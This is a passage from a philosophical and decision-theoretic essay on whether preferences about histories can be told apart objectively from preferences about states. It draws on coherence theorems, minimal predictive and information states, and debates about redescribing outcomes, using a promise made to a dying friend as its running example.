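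Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has used a construction of this kind to criticize an argument that intelligent agents must pursue goals. The argument starts from theorems showing that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. But if utility can depend on whole histories, any behaviour fits some utility function, so knowing that one exists does not help an observer predict what the agent will do next. Shah concludes that the argument needs a further assumption about what the agent's utility depends on.

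If people can define the state however they like, every preference counts as a preference about states. If they can define the utility however they like, every behaviour counts as expressing a preference about histories. Whether an agent "cares about history" would then depend on the speaker's notation rather than on the agent.

### Fixing what the utility is about

John Wentworth and David Lorell reply to this kind of criticism in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. They argue that coherence is always relative to a utility over some particular thing, so calling an agent coherent is meaningful only once someone has specified that thing. In their theorem, it is the state of the world at a final time $T$, so nothing that happens before $T$ has any value in itself. At each time $t$ the agent is in a state $S[t]$ and takes an action $A[t]$, which together determine the next state $S[t+1]$.

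Some policies are then optimal only if all final states are equally valuable, in which case every policy is optimal. For example, suppose that the agent can get from any state to any other in one step, but its policy is always to stay where it is. If this policy is optimal, $A$ must be worth at least as much as $B$, because an agent that starts in $A$ ends there when it could have ended in $B$. Likewise, $B$ must be worth at least as much as $A$, so the two are equally valuable. The same argument applies to every pair of states.

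A small change to the story of Ann and Ben brings it under the theorem. Suppose that the agent has to hand over the money while the friend is still alive. The two histories are in different states at that point, since the agent could still ask for the name again. It can pay either person from either state. Then the friend dies, and the only difference left is who has the money. An agent that keeps its promise pays Ann in one case and Ben in the other, so

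$$v(\text{Ann has it}) \ge v(\text{Ben has it}) \quad\text{and}\quad v(\text{Ben has it}) \ge v(\text{Ann has it}).$$

The two values are equal, and no values over the final states can explain why the agent paid the person it had promised to pay.

Now write the name into the final state as well. There are four final states instead of two, and the agent can reach only two of them from each starting point. Its choices never conflict, and it is optimal if the two states in which the right person has the money are worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The theorem therefore rules something out only when different histories lead to the same state. Wentworth and Lorell take the states as given, so their reply shows that someone has to fix the states but doesn't settle how. (Their setting also has no uncertainty. They note that the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in.)

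### The case for objectivity

The minimal predictive state fills this gap, because the environment channel alone determines which histories merge. Including the name would make the state larger than prediction requires. Since the smallest state is unique, two researchers who agree about the environment channel must also agree about which histories are equivalent. One may store the state as a list of predictions and the other as the activations of a neural network, but once they remove redundant detail, both models merge the same histories.

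The distinction also depends on the preference, which gives a ranking of plans after each history. These rankings either agree for every pair of equivalent histories or they don't. Whether they agree depends on both the environment and the preference, but it isn't a matter of convention, just as it isn't a matter of convention whether a key opens a lock.

Shah's construction is compatible with this version of the distinction. An agent that keeps its promise maximizes some utility over histories, as every agent does, but the distinction depends on whether the utility ranks plans the same way after equivalent histories, and this agent's utility doesn't. Choosing different numbers for the utility doesn't change this, since any numbers that represent the same preference give the same rankings.

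People can also be wrong about whether a concern is non-Markov. Suppose a neighbour heard the friend through the wall and would tell anyone who asked, but the agent doesn't know this. The agent believes that its concern for the promise is non-Markov, but the two histories are in different predictive states, so a reward that depends on the state could express the concern. The agent's preference would have been the same without the neighbour. So once a state has been defined, whether the concern is non-Markov depends on facts about the world. This doesn't show that prediction is the right basis for the definition, since people can also misapply a classification that somebody made up.

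Inertness depends on what an agent can observe, so a better microscope could turn a non-Markov preference into a Markov one. A defender of the view can accept this and still hold that the distinction is objective. Whether a radio can pick up a station also depends on its aerial, but it is still a matter of fact.

### The smallest state that a preference needs

The predictive state contains the information needed to predict the environment. Haskell offers a matching construction for the information a preference requires. If that were equally well defined, the case for objectivity would be stronger, because an agent's preference memory would be the difference between two things that nobody chose.

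His agent lives through periods 0 to $T$. In each period it sees one of finitely many physical states and chooses how much to consume. Its history lists the states and consumption so far. A plan specifies how much to consume now and after every possible sequence of later states. The agent must be able to compare "life paths", which each join a past history to a future plan. It can therefore judge which of two plans is better after its actual past, and also whether a given plan is better after an elating past than after a traumatic one.

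Haskell groups the histories backwards from the end. Two complete histories belong together if they have the same utility. Two shorter histories of the same length belong together if they meet three conditions:

1. They end in the same physical state.
2. For every plan, the agent is indifferent between following it after one history and following it after the other.
3. They still belong together after any common next step, meaning the same consumption followed by the same physical state.

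He calls each group a preference-augmented state. The last condition lets the agent work out its new state from the old one and the latest events, without going back to the history. Causal states have this property automatically, but the definition of preference-augmented states has to require it.

No smaller state would be enough. Let $\sigma$ be any other summary of the history that determines the current physical state and the utility of every plan, and that the agent can update from its old value and the latest step. Suppose that $\sigma(h) = \sigma(h')$. We show, working back from the end, that $h$ and $h'$ belong together in Haskell's grouping. If they are complete, they have the same utility, so they belong together. If they are shorter, they have the same physical state and give every plan the same utility, which satisfies the first two conditions. After any common next step $x$,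 the updating rule gives $\sigma(hx) = \sigma(h'x)$. Since we have already proved the claim for histories one step longer, $hx$ and $h'x$ belong together, which is the third condition. Every such summary therefore either matches Haskell's grouping or divides it more finely.

The backward argument needs a last period, so the result covers only finite horizons. The result assumes that the physical states form a Markov chain that consumption doesn't influence, which is a substantial restriction for an agent that acts on its environment. Haskell also assumes six axioms and a technical richness condition, so that the agent can work out a plan's value from the plan's current consumption and the values of what may follow. The axioms require, for example, that the agent's comparisons be complete, continuous and consistent over time, and that the agent prefer more consumption now if everything afterwards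 is equally good.

The view that the distinction is objective depends most on the assumption that the physical state is given in advance. The construction only adds to that state. Suppose a modeller describes the physical state after the death as either "friend dead, said Ann" or "friend dead, said Ben". The first condition already keeps the two histories apart, so the agent seems to need no preference memory. If the modeller writes only "friend dead", the agent needs some. So we can't determine from Haskell's theorem alone whether promise-keeping is a preference about states or about histories.

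Using the minimal predictive state as the physical state takes this choice away from the modeller. To fit the example to the model, let the agent decide in the last period what share $c$ of the money goes to Ann, with the rest going to Ben. The terminal utility is $c$ if the friend said "Ann" and $1-c$ if the friend said "Ben". The two histories meet the first condition because they end in the same physical state, but they fail the second because the plan $c = 1$ is worth 1 after "Ann" and 0 after "Ben". The smallest augmented state therefore contains the predictive state and the name. It leaves out the colour of the friend's shirt if the colour predicts nothing and the agent doesn't care about it.

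Haskell also proves that, under some continuity conditions, a policy that depends only on the augmented state can do as well as any policy that uses the full history. The proof also requires the agent's options to depend only on that state. If the agent lost access to its bank account because of something it did last year, the state would have to include this too, whether or not the agent cared about it.

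### A penalty that changes no choice

A past lie that counts as a fixed loss of 1 changes no later choice, but it can still enlarge Haskell's state. If every plan is worth 1 less after the lie than after an honest past, the two histories do not meet his second condition.

Whether this happens depends on how the agent judges a life that includes the lie. Suppose one agent always evaluates its life as a whole, so years later it still counts the life with the lie as worse by 1. A second agent subtracts 1 when it decides whether to lie, but afterwards compares life paths only by what is still to come. Both agents lie in the same circumstances and make the same choices afterwards. Haskell's conditions separate the histories with and without the lie for the first agent but merge them for the second.

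No choice could reveal this difference, because nobody can choose today whether to have lied last year. We could only ask the agents which past they would rather have had. Their answers may help us understand what they value, but would be a poor basis for deciding whether an agent has to remember the lie.

If we care only about choice, we can easily fix this by replacing the second condition with the requirement that the agent rank plans in the same order after both histories. For an agent that maximizes expected utility and whose preferences are consistent over time, the third condition then follows from the others. After the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, it ranks two plans the same way it ranked, before acting, two longer plans that both begin with $a$ and differ only in what the agent does if it sees $o$. So if the agent ranked the longer plans in the same order after both histories,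 it also ranks the later plans in the same order.

This grouping is minimal by the same proof as before, since any summary that determines both the predictive state and the ranking of plans has to separate every pair of histories that the grouping separates. The grouping is essentially the redefined state that Pitis proposed for agents that violate his Markov assumption, and it merges the lie with the honest past for both agents. It suits the defender of objectivity better, because it makes preference memory unique without relying on comparisons that affect no choice. Haskell has a reason to keep the finer grouping, because his method of finding the best policy passes the values themselves back from each period to the previous one.

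### Testing an agent on equivalent histories

If a preference is non-Markov, an experimenter should be able to detect it by putting an agent in two equivalent histories and seeing whether it chooses differently. In the Ann and Ben case, the experimenter could run the story many times, draw the name at random each time and record whom the agent pays. Each run needs a fresh copy of the agent, or a new person, because an agent that remembers an earlier run has a different history. The experimenter has to know which name was drawn to interpret the results, but this is harmless as long as neither the experimenter nor the notes can affect anything the agent might later observe.

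A difference in choices doesn't always mean that the agent cares about the name, because it may be indifferent between Ann and Ben and just pay the person whose name it heard last. A small bonus for paying Ben can show whether the agent cares. Suppose the bonus is $b$ and keeping the promise is worth 1. After "Ann", paying Ann is worth 1 and paying Ben is worth $b$. After "Ben", paying Ann is worth 0 and paying Ben is worth $1+b$. With $b = 0.1$, an indifferent agent always pays Ben, while one that values the promise still pays Ann after "Ann".

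A large bonus can also hide an agent's concern for its promise. With $b = 2$, both agents pay Ben every time. The agent that values its promise chooses differently after the two histories only if $b$ lies between $-1$ and 1. So if an agent makes the same choice after both histories, the experimenter learns something about how it ranks those options, but not its whole ranking. A good test would vary the bonus to find where the agent switches.

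Some agents choose partly at random, and then a single pair of runs is worthless. The experimenter has to compare frequencies, but these can differ even when the ranking doesn't. In one common model of noisy choice, an agent picks $A$ over $B$ with probability

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}} .$$

A constant penalty for a past lie cancels in $v_A - v_B$ and leaves the frequency unchanged, but a multiplier can change the frequency without changing which option is better. If the miner's trip to the marketplace is worth 1 with gold and 1.1 with platinum, and staying put is worth 0, the miner goes 73.1 percent of the time with gold and 75.0 percent of the time with platinum. To show that the ranking has reversed, the experimenter would need to find that the more frequent choice changes. It does change in the case of the promise, where the agent pays Ann 73 percent of the time after "Ann"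 and 27 percent of the time after "Ben".

False beliefs are a more serious complication. An agent may keep its promise because it suspects that someone overheard and would think badly of it for breaking its word. It then doesn't believe the two histories are equivalent, and it may care only about its future reputation. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to ask for the agent's predictions as well as observe its choices. If its predictions are the same after both names and it still pays different people, the difference can't come from what it expects to observe.

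It could still come from beliefs about things the agent will never observe. Haskell points out that behaviour may not reveal whether a memory works through an agent's beliefs, its tastes or both. In the cave with the buried valve, an agent that remembers leaving the valve open may think the chance of a leak is 0.2 and value the harm at $-10$. Another may think the chance is only 0.02 but value a harm it could have prevented at $-100$. Both expect to lose 2, so both refuse the same offers. Both have a preference memory, which the test detects without showing why it matters to them.

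The test also assumes that the experimenter knows the histories are equivalent, but no finite amount of data can establish that two probabilities are exactly equal. If nobody reveals the name in 1,000 independent runs, the chance that somebody will on the next run could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

A tiny change in probability can change how the definition classifies a preference. Suppose there is one chance in a million that a witness will appear after the payment and announce the name. The two histories now belong to different predictive states, so a reward on those states can express the concern for the promise, and the preference has become Markov. But little has changed for the agent. Forgetting the name worsens its predictions by less than a millionth of a bit and lowers its average score from 1.0 to 0.7. If the witness is impossible,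 forgetting doesn't worsen its predictions at all and lowers its score by the same 0.3. A defender of the view would do better to report both losses than to give a yes-or-no answer, which hides how similar these cases are. The losses are equally facts about the environment and the preference, and they don't jump when the probability moves from zero to one in a million.

### What a Markov reward rules out

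Even if there is a fact about whether a preference is Markov, that fact might say little about how an agent behaves. It says very little if rewards may depend on actions. Let $\pi$ be any deterministic policy that depends only on the predictive state, and define

$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a = \pi(s),\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ always scores 0, and an agent that might depart from it has a negative expected score, so $\pi$ is strictly better than every policy that behaves differently. This is Shah's construction with the state in place of the history. It works for an agent that walks in circles, and for one that gives its money away every Tuesday if the state determines the day of the week.

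A Markov reward does rule out strict preferences that depend on inert events. Suppose that a policy is strictly optimal for some additive Markov reward but chooses differently after two equivalent histories $h$ and $h'$ of the same length. From then on, the reward an agent can expect from any plan depends only on the plan and the shared state $s$. Let $f$ be what the policy does after $h$, and $f'$ what it does after $h'$. Each is the best plan available from $s$, so

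$$V(s,f) = V(s,f').$$

The agent could therefore follow $f'$ after $h$ and do just as well, which contradicts the assumption that its policy was strictly optimal. A deterministic policy can thus be strictly optimal for an additive Markov reward if and only if it never treats equivalent histories of the same length differently. (If equivalent histories can have different lengths, the reward needs an infinite horizon and a fixed discount for the same argument to cover them.)

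The restriction comes entirely from merging equivalent histories. If no two histories were equivalent, a Markov reward could make any deterministic policy strictly optimal. Even when histories merge, the restriction doesn't separate moral rules from the pursuit of results. "Never lie" and "Pay the person you promised to pay" are both rules about how to act, and neither aims at a particular outcome. The first concerns the current action, so a Markov reward can express it as long as the state and the action determine what counts as a lie, but a Markov reward can't express the second when only the agent remembers the name.

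### Rewards that depend only on states

The restriction becomes much stronger if rewards attach to states alone. The agent then has no direct reason to prefer one action to another, and can prefer it only because of where it leads. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and doing as well as possible afterwards is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

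If rewards depend only on states, two actions that lead to the same next states with the same probabilities have the same value. Suppose an agent can lie or tell the truth, and the choice makes no difference to what comes next. Then no such reward can make honesty strictly better, even before the agent has spoken.

Requiring rewards to depend only on states also rules out many policies that have nothing to do with inert events. In a world of ten rooms, for example, an agent can stay where it is or move directly to any other room, and its predictive state is the room it is in. A deterministic policy assigns a destination to each room, so there are $10^{10}$ such policies. If rewards may depend on actions, every one of them is strictly optimal for some reward. If rewards depend only on the room, the value of a move depends only on where the agent ends up, so the best destination is the same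 from every room. Only the ten policies that always go to one particular room and stay there can then be strictly optimal.

Wentworth and Lorell rely on the same contrast. Their theorem assigns value only at the final time, and they stress that this is essential because rewards at earlier steps could make any policy optimal. They compare a goal to an electric field, which can take any form if charges can be placed freely, but only certain forms in a region without charges. Similarly, an observer can learn about an agent's goals from its behaviour mainly where the agent is acting for the sake of something later, and not where its rewards attach directly to what it is doing.

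How much a reward on states can express depends on the environment. If every room had a counter that recorded each visit and nobody could alter it, the agent would never return to exactly the same state, and a reward on states could depend on how often it had visited each room. If the environment kept a permanent record of every action and observation, and the agent could consult it, no two histories would be equivalent, and a reward on states could express anything that a utility over histories could. For example, a reward on states can penalize every lie in a town that keeps an unalterable public transcript of all conversations, but not in a town where some lies leave no trace.

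## The view that the distinction is only renamed

A sceptic can accept that the environment fixes the minimal predictive state and still deny that anyone has learned much about preferences. People already distinguished preferences about how things stand from preferences about how things came about. The new version distinguishes preferences that depend only on the predictive state from those that depend on something more. This wording is exact, but somebody had to choose it, and a different choice would have put promise-keeping in the other category.

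### The same result for any summary

Let $\sigma$ be any rule for summarizing histories, and suppose that an agent ranks its plans differently after $h$ and $h'$ even though $\sigma(h) = \sigma(h')$. Then its ranking isn't a function of $\sigma$, whether or not $\sigma$ has anything to do with prediction. So whether a preference is a function of the summary depends on which summary one starts from.

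Suppose that after the friend's death the agent reads a notice saying whether the buses are running. It can pay from its phone, so the buses make no difference to the payment. One can group the four possible histories by what they predict or by whom the friend named:

| History | Grouped by prediction | Grouped by name |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann", buses running | buses | Ann |
| "Ann", no buses | no buses | Ann |
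| "Ben", buses running | buses | Ben |
| "Ben", no buses | no buses | Ben |

If the groups in the last column are the states, promise-keeping depends only on the state. Wanting to get home quickly now depends on history instead, because an agent that wants this goes to the bus stop in one case and walks in the other, and both cases belong to the same state.

Not every grouping can serve as a state. Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, treat a robot's memory as a label on its history. They require that the robot can work out each new label from the old one, its latest action and what it has just sensed. A label that records only whether the robot has repeated one action for more than three stages doesn't meet this requirement, because it doesn't include the count so far. The grouping by name does, since the name never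 changes once the friend has said it.

The defender of objectivity relied on the fact that the smallest predictive state is unique. But Sakcak and colleagues show that the smallest adequate memory for a given task is also unique under fairly general conditions, whether or not the task is prediction. Let $\ell(h)$ be whatever someone wants to be able to read off the state, and define

$$h \sim h' \iff \ell(hw) = \ell(h'w) \quad \text{for every continuation } w, \text{ including the empty one.}$$

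As with Haskell's states, no coarser summary that the agent can update would determine $\ell$. If $\ell$ gives the probability of each next observation under each action, these states are the minimal predictive states. If $\ell$ gives the name that the friend said, they are the groups in the last column of the table. Each set of states is unique for its choice of $\ell$, so uniqueness is no reason to prefer one set to the other.

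The Markov property doesn't settle the matter either. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging State and History Representations* that a state that only has to predict its own next value can be a constant, since a constant never changes. At the other extreme, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) note in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* that the complete history of observations is always Markov.

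Prediction has the advantage that one can specify it without mentioning anybody's preferences. An engineer could work out the predictive states of a building before deciding what a robot in it should want. Most rival standards don't allow this. Of those that Ni and colleagues compare, one keeps whatever determines the best achievable return, and the others also require the state to predict reward. The grouping by name exists only because somebody was thinking about the promise. If we choose a state to suit a preference, the preference will naturally be about that state. But a preference may or may not be about the predictive state, and the case of the neighbour who overhears the name shows that the answer can change.

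A state could also be defined as a constant or as the complete history without mentioning preferences, but neither definition is of much use here. Even wanting to catch a bus that is running counts as caring about history if the state is a constant, and nothing counts if the state is the complete history. A state defined by prediction lies between them because it keeps exactly the information that bears on what the agent may still observe. This reason will not convince someone who thinks a state should do some other job, but the definition was at least not chosen to get a particular answer.

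The theory of prediction does leave open where the agent ends and the environment begins. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that the state an agent constructs for itself is "agent-specific and subjective", and they discuss an example from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Inga remembers the address of a museum. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Suppose each of them is alone with the dying friend and hears "Ann", which Otto writes down. If the notebook belongs to Otto's environment, the name predicts what he will see when he opens it. "Ann" and "Ben" then put him in different predictive states, and a reward on those states can express his concern for the promise. No such reward can express Inga's concern, although she and Otto pay the same person for the same reason. If the notebook counts as part of Otto, this difference disappears.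 A defender can reply that the answer is definite once someone has drawn the boundary, but the theory doesn't determine where to draw it.

### States that must also predict reward

Control theorists often want a state to determine rewards as well as observations, and in their usage the name that the friend said is part of the state. In *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020) describe an environment as a box that takes an action at each step and outputs an observation and a reward. The reward may depend on all the box's inputs so far. The agent chooses based on its past actions and observations, which need not include the rewards, so this set-up can represent a promise that nobody can confirm was kept.

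An information state is a summary $Z_t = \sigma_t(H_t)$ of the history that determines the expected reward of each action and predicts its own next value, the same two conditions as in the example of the buried valve but with rewards in place of costs:

$$E[R_t \mid H_t = h, A_t = a] = E[R_t \mid Z_t = \sigma_t(h), A_t = a],$$

$$P(Z_{t+1} \in B \mid H_t = h, A_t = a) = P(Z_{t+1} \in B \mid Z_t = \sigma_t(h), A_t = a) \quad \text{for every set } B \text{ of values}.$$

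These conditions are enough for planning. The value of an action is its expected reward plus the expected value from the next step onwards, and one can compute both from the summary alone by working backwards from the last step. As a result, an agent that acts on an information state does as well as the best agent with access to the entire history (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024, *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*).

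Let the reward be 1 for paying the person the friend named and 0 for paying the other. A summary that merged the two histories could give only one expected reward for paying Ann, although the reward differs between them, so every information state for this agent must include the name. The reward then depends only on the state and the action, and promise-keeping is Markov.

An information state can also leave out things that the predictive state keeps. If the agent cares only about its promise, it can satisfy both conditions by recording the name and whether it has paid, and ignore the buses. Subramanian and colleagues describe a system with two parts that evolve independently once the agent has chosen its action, where only the first part affects the reward. The first part alone is an information state, even though the agent also sees the second part and can't predict it from the first. They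 compare this to the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent wastes effort trying to predict a screen of static.

Adopting this definition here would remove the contrast we wanted to examine. Subramanian and colleagues note that the complete history is always an information state, so some information state makes a reward Markov however it depends on the past. Nobody would need preference memory, because the definition would already include it in the state.

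The definition also makes the state depend on how the modeller writes down a preference. For the agent that counts an old lie as a fixed loss of 1, the modeller can subtract the 1 either when the agent lies or at the end of its life. Without discounting, the totals are the same, so the two versions rank all plans alike. But in the first version an information state can omit the lie once the agent has told it, while in the second it has to include the lie until the end. A history-independent ranking doesn't have this problem, because it refers only to the order of plans.

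None of this makes the control theorists' usage wrong for planning, and they know that others use the term differently. Subramanian and colleagues contrast their definition with the traditional one, in which a state must determine how inputs lead to outputs, and note that predictive state representations are sufficient for future observations "but not necessarily rewards". Ni and colleagues list predicting rewards and predicting observations as separate conditions, so either can be required without the other. A method's name doesn't reliably show which conditions it meets, since their survey includes a 2019 method called "Causal States" that predicts both. Haskell describes his augmented state as effectively an information state for evaluating preferences, but he still keeps the physical state and the preference memory separate within it.

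A state that predicts both observations and this agent's rewards would contain the minimal predictive state and the name. A control theorist who calls the promise Markov and a physicist who calls it non-Markov can agree on this and on how much the agent loses by forgetting the name. They disagree only about which summary should be called the state, and the sceptic is right to the extent that the use of the word "Markov" depends on that choice.

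### Outcomes that include how they came about

Decision theorists have had a similar dispute about what belongs in an outcome. In the 1990s the economist Amartya Sen distinguished between culmination outcomes, which include only how things end up, and comprehensive outcomes, which also include how they came about. In one of his examples, a guest who sees a single apple left in the basket politely takes nothing, but would have taken one if there had been two. Adding an apple seems to reverse the guest's preference between having an apple and having nothing. The reversal disappears if "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different outcomes.

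On this approach, the agent's preference about its promise is an ordinary preference about outcomes. "Ann has the money, as promised" and "Ann has the money, although the agent promised it to Ben" are different comprehensive outcomes, and the agent prefers the first. Vallentyne's world scenarios, which include the past, serve the same purpose in moral philosophy. So the sceptic can say that a preference "over histories" is just a preference over outcomes described in more detail. Decision theorists often redescribe outcomes in this way. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) examines redescription as a general strategy for defending the axioms against counterexamples, including Sen's. *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli 2020) reports that the philosopher Richard Bradley largely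 endorses this strategy.

Redescribing outcomes is risky because it can make any choices look consistent. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome describes Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him, but he prefers climbing mountains to staying at home because staying at home would then be cowardly. These preferences form a circle unless staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone climbing. If such distinctions are always allowed, three choices between two options each can involve six different outcomes. No outcome then appears twice, so no circle can form, and the requirement that preferences be transitive rules out nothing.

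Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, Maurice avoids inconsistency only if the cowardice of staying at home is a good reason to care which trip he turned down. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) explains that Broome uses the rule to attack the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable, since judging whether preferences are coherent requires a prior view about which distinctions are reasonable. The essay replies that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem contains everything relevant to the agent, and so does not address whether the description is legitimate. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* reviews the main attempts to restrict redescription and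 concludes that they leave the requirements of rationality either too permissive or unjustified.

Some limits on redescription don't depend on a theory of good reasons. In *Consequentialize This* (2011), the philosopher Campbell Brown argues that some moral theories can't be recast as consequentialist, that is, as telling everyone to bring about the best available outcome. He argues that this is so even if an outcome is a whole possible world, because a single ranking of worlds has to work for every agent and every choice. Suppose a theory tells each person to keep their own promises, even when breaking one would lead two other people to keep theirs. I should then prefer the world in which I keep my promise and they break theirs, while they should each prefer the world in which they keep theirs and I break mine. No single ranking gives both results. Nor can a ranking reproduce a moral dilemma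 in which every available action is wrong, since out of finitely many options at least one must rank at least as high as every other. Brown's remaining condition is that a theory's verdicts about different sets of options must be consistent with one another.

Brown's limits show that calling a theory consequentialist isn't empty, but they don't distinguish caring about the past from caring about the present. Only one agent has to choose between Ann and Ben, and a single ranking fits the case, with every world in which the right person gets the money ranked above every world in which the wrong person does.

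A predictive standard does separate the two. It counts two pasts as the same when nothing the agent could do later would tell them apart. We can apply it to Ann and Ben without knowing whether promises to the dead are binding, but we need to know that to apply Broome's rule. Under his rule, the two ways for Ann to have the money are different outcomes if the promise gives the agent a reason. Otherwise they are the same outcome, and the agent is irrational to prefer one of them. Prediction is the better standard for classifying preferences because people who disagree about promises can still agree about the classification.

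But Broome wanted to know which preferences are rational, and prediction is a poor guide to that. It separates pasts that differ only trivially, as long as the difference leaves a trace. If Maurice stays at home with an unused ticket in his drawer, his predictive state depends on the destination printed on it, and so on which trip he turned down. His preferences are then consistent whether or not cowardice is a good reason for them. Broome's worry that requiring consistency would rule nothing out therefore returns wherever rejected options leave traces, as they usually do.

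Finding out what a preference requires an agent to remember is a different project from finding out whether the preference is reasonable. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point about decision theory. Some theorists define utility over material goods alone and revise the rule of expected utility to explain people's choices, while others keep the rule and count more than material goods as part of the outcomes. Schwarz finds it unfortunate that both groups call their work "expected utility theory", because their projects are different.

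### Whether the distinction matters

The sceptic's remaining argument is that nothing follows from the classification. Promise-keeping may require more than the predictive state, but that doesn't make it irrational, unnatural or unlikely in a capable agent.

This objection is compatible with the distinction being well defined. The distinction is well defined if the environment channel, the agent's boundary and the agent's preference together determine whether equivalent histories lead to different rankings. It matters only if knowing the answer tells us something else we want to know. The existence of rival summaries doesn't make the predictive classification less definite, just as being able to measure a person's weight doesn't make their height less definite. But someone has to explain why prediction is the right thing to compare preferences with, so the rival summaries bear on whether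 the distinction matters. The control theorists' definition affects only the use of a word. Free redescription of outcomes makes the distinction poorly defined only when people contrast states with histories without specifying which pasts count as the same, and a predictive standard provides that specification.

The agent that keeps its promise to Ann or Ben is not irrational by the usual tests. It maximizes the expected value of one fixed utility function over complete histories. Its preferences are complete and transitive, it carries out its earlier plans, and nobody can use a series of trades to make it worse off by its own standards. Haskell's axioms of ordering, continuity and consistency over time also allow preferences that depend on history.

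A theorem by Pitis goes further, because it shows that reasonable requirements can force an agent to depend on its history even when nobody cares about the past. Suppose a household robot serves Alice and Bob, who discount the future at different rates $\gamma_A$ and $\gamma_B$. If the robot maximizes expected utility, and is indifferent whenever both of them are, a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi says that its values must be a weighted sum of theirs, with fixed weights $w_A$ and $w_B$. Consider two plans that begin with the same action. Let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the differences between the plans for Alice and for Bob, as valued after that action. Before the action, the difference for the robot is

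$$w_A\gamma_A D_A + w_B\gamma_B D_B .$$

If the robot had a Markov reward and a discount $\gamma$ of its own, the difference would also have to equal

$$\gamma\,(w_A D_A + w_B D_B).$$

Comparing two plans between which Alice is indifferent gives $D_A = 0$ and therefore $\gamma = \gamma_B$, while comparing two plans between which Bob is indifferent gives $\gamma = \gamma_A$. Both equations can hold only if Alice and Bob are equally patient.

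To stick to the plan that is best at the start, the robot has to multiply Alice's weight by $\gamma_A$ and Bob's by $\gamma_B$ at each step. If the weights start equal and the discounts are 0.5 for Alice and 0.9 for Bob, Bob's interests count 1.8 times as much as Alice's after one step and about 19 times as much after five. If nothing in the house shows how much time has passed, knowing the number of steps does not help the robot predict anything, but the robot still has to remember it to set the weights. Pitis restores a Markov reward by adding one number per objective to the state. Non-Markov preferences therefore include both this bookkeeping and loyalty to a dead friend, so they are unlikely to have a single moral or psychological explanation.

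Capable agents may also have preferences that are not Markov. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying a learning agent's objective. Several of them let success depend on what happened earlier. Reward machines do this with a small memory, and temporal logic formulas do it by stating conditions on the order of events. Subramani and colleagues found that no formalism is both able to express nearly everything and easy to optimize with current techniques, and they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general. That may give engineers a reason to prefer simple Markov rewards, but the reason is the difficulty of training, and it would apply just as much to objectives that depend on past events with plenty of traces.

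The classification has a consequence that doesn't depend on any view about what is rational or natural. If an engineer compresses an agent's memory as far as possible without making its predictions worse, the agent can lose the ability to keep its promises reliably. Checking its forecasts would not reveal the problem, because they would be as good as before.

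## The view that only present traces can matter

An agent that has forgotten the name cannot act on its promise, however much it once cared about it. Some people conclude that nobody ever cares about anything beyond present traces, such as memories and records, even when they say they care about the past. A more radical view holds that when no trace of an event remains, there is no longer any fact about it to care about.

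### What a preference is about

In an online exchange, one person imagines getting $100 by earning it, receiving it as a gift, or stealing it, and prefers them in that order. Another answers that the present state of the world fully captures this preference, because the person wants to remember having earned the money and wants others to remember it too. The second person argues that nobody has access to the past itself, so only the knowledge of it held in an agent's present self can guide a decision. For any agent that cares about history, there should then be another that cares only about the present and the future and always makes the same choices. The first person replies that this shows only that people can be fooled. Someone who is fooled for life will behave as if they got what they wanted, even though they didn't.

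Writing out the agent's calculation separates what it wants from the evidence it uses. Let $m$ be what the agent remembers, $e$ what really happened and $a$ an action. Then

$$E[U \mid m, a] = \sum_e P(e \mid m)\,U(e,a).$$

The agent uses its memory to estimate how likely each past event is, but its utility depends on which event occurred. Suppose the agent remembers hearing "Ann" and such memories are right 95 percent of the time. If keeping the promise is worth 1 and breaking it is worth 0, paying Ann is worth 0.95, because the friend may have said "Ben". An agent that only wanted its payment to match its memory would value paying Ann at 1. While the friend is still alive, an agent that wants to keep its promise would sacrifice up to 0.05 in utility for the chance to ask again, but an agent that only wants to match its memory would sacrifice nothing.

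The claim about matching choices is true in one sense. The formula gives one number for each memory and action, so we can call that number $u(m,a)$ and say that the agent maximizes a utility that depends only on its present memory and its action. But this is another description of the same agent, and we can work out $u$ only by asking what probably happened and how much it matters. The description is as uninformative as the construction that represents any behaviour as the pursuit of some utility.

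The claim is false if it means that the agent values the memories it will end up with. Suppose the agent could keep the money, which is worth 0.5, and take a pill that costs 0.1 and makes it remember having paid the right person. If it wants to keep its promise, paying is worth 1 and taking the pill is worth 0.4. If it wants to remember keeping its promise, paying is still worth 1, but taking the pill is worth 1.4. The agent has the same memory in both cases when it decides, but it chooses differently.

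If people refuse the pill because taking it would feel bad at the time, that feeling would have to outweigh everything the pill offers. It would also need an explanation, because a person who wanted only pleasant memories would have no reason to feel it.

### Choices made before the event

Choices made in advance are a cleaner test of this view, because the agent has no memory of the event yet and may never have one. Suppose a killer is about to shoot someone and then murder a million other people, but offers to spare the others if the victim first accepts a slap in the face. The victim will die either way and never learn what happened to the others. A victim who accepts the slap can't be doing so for the sake of a later memory.

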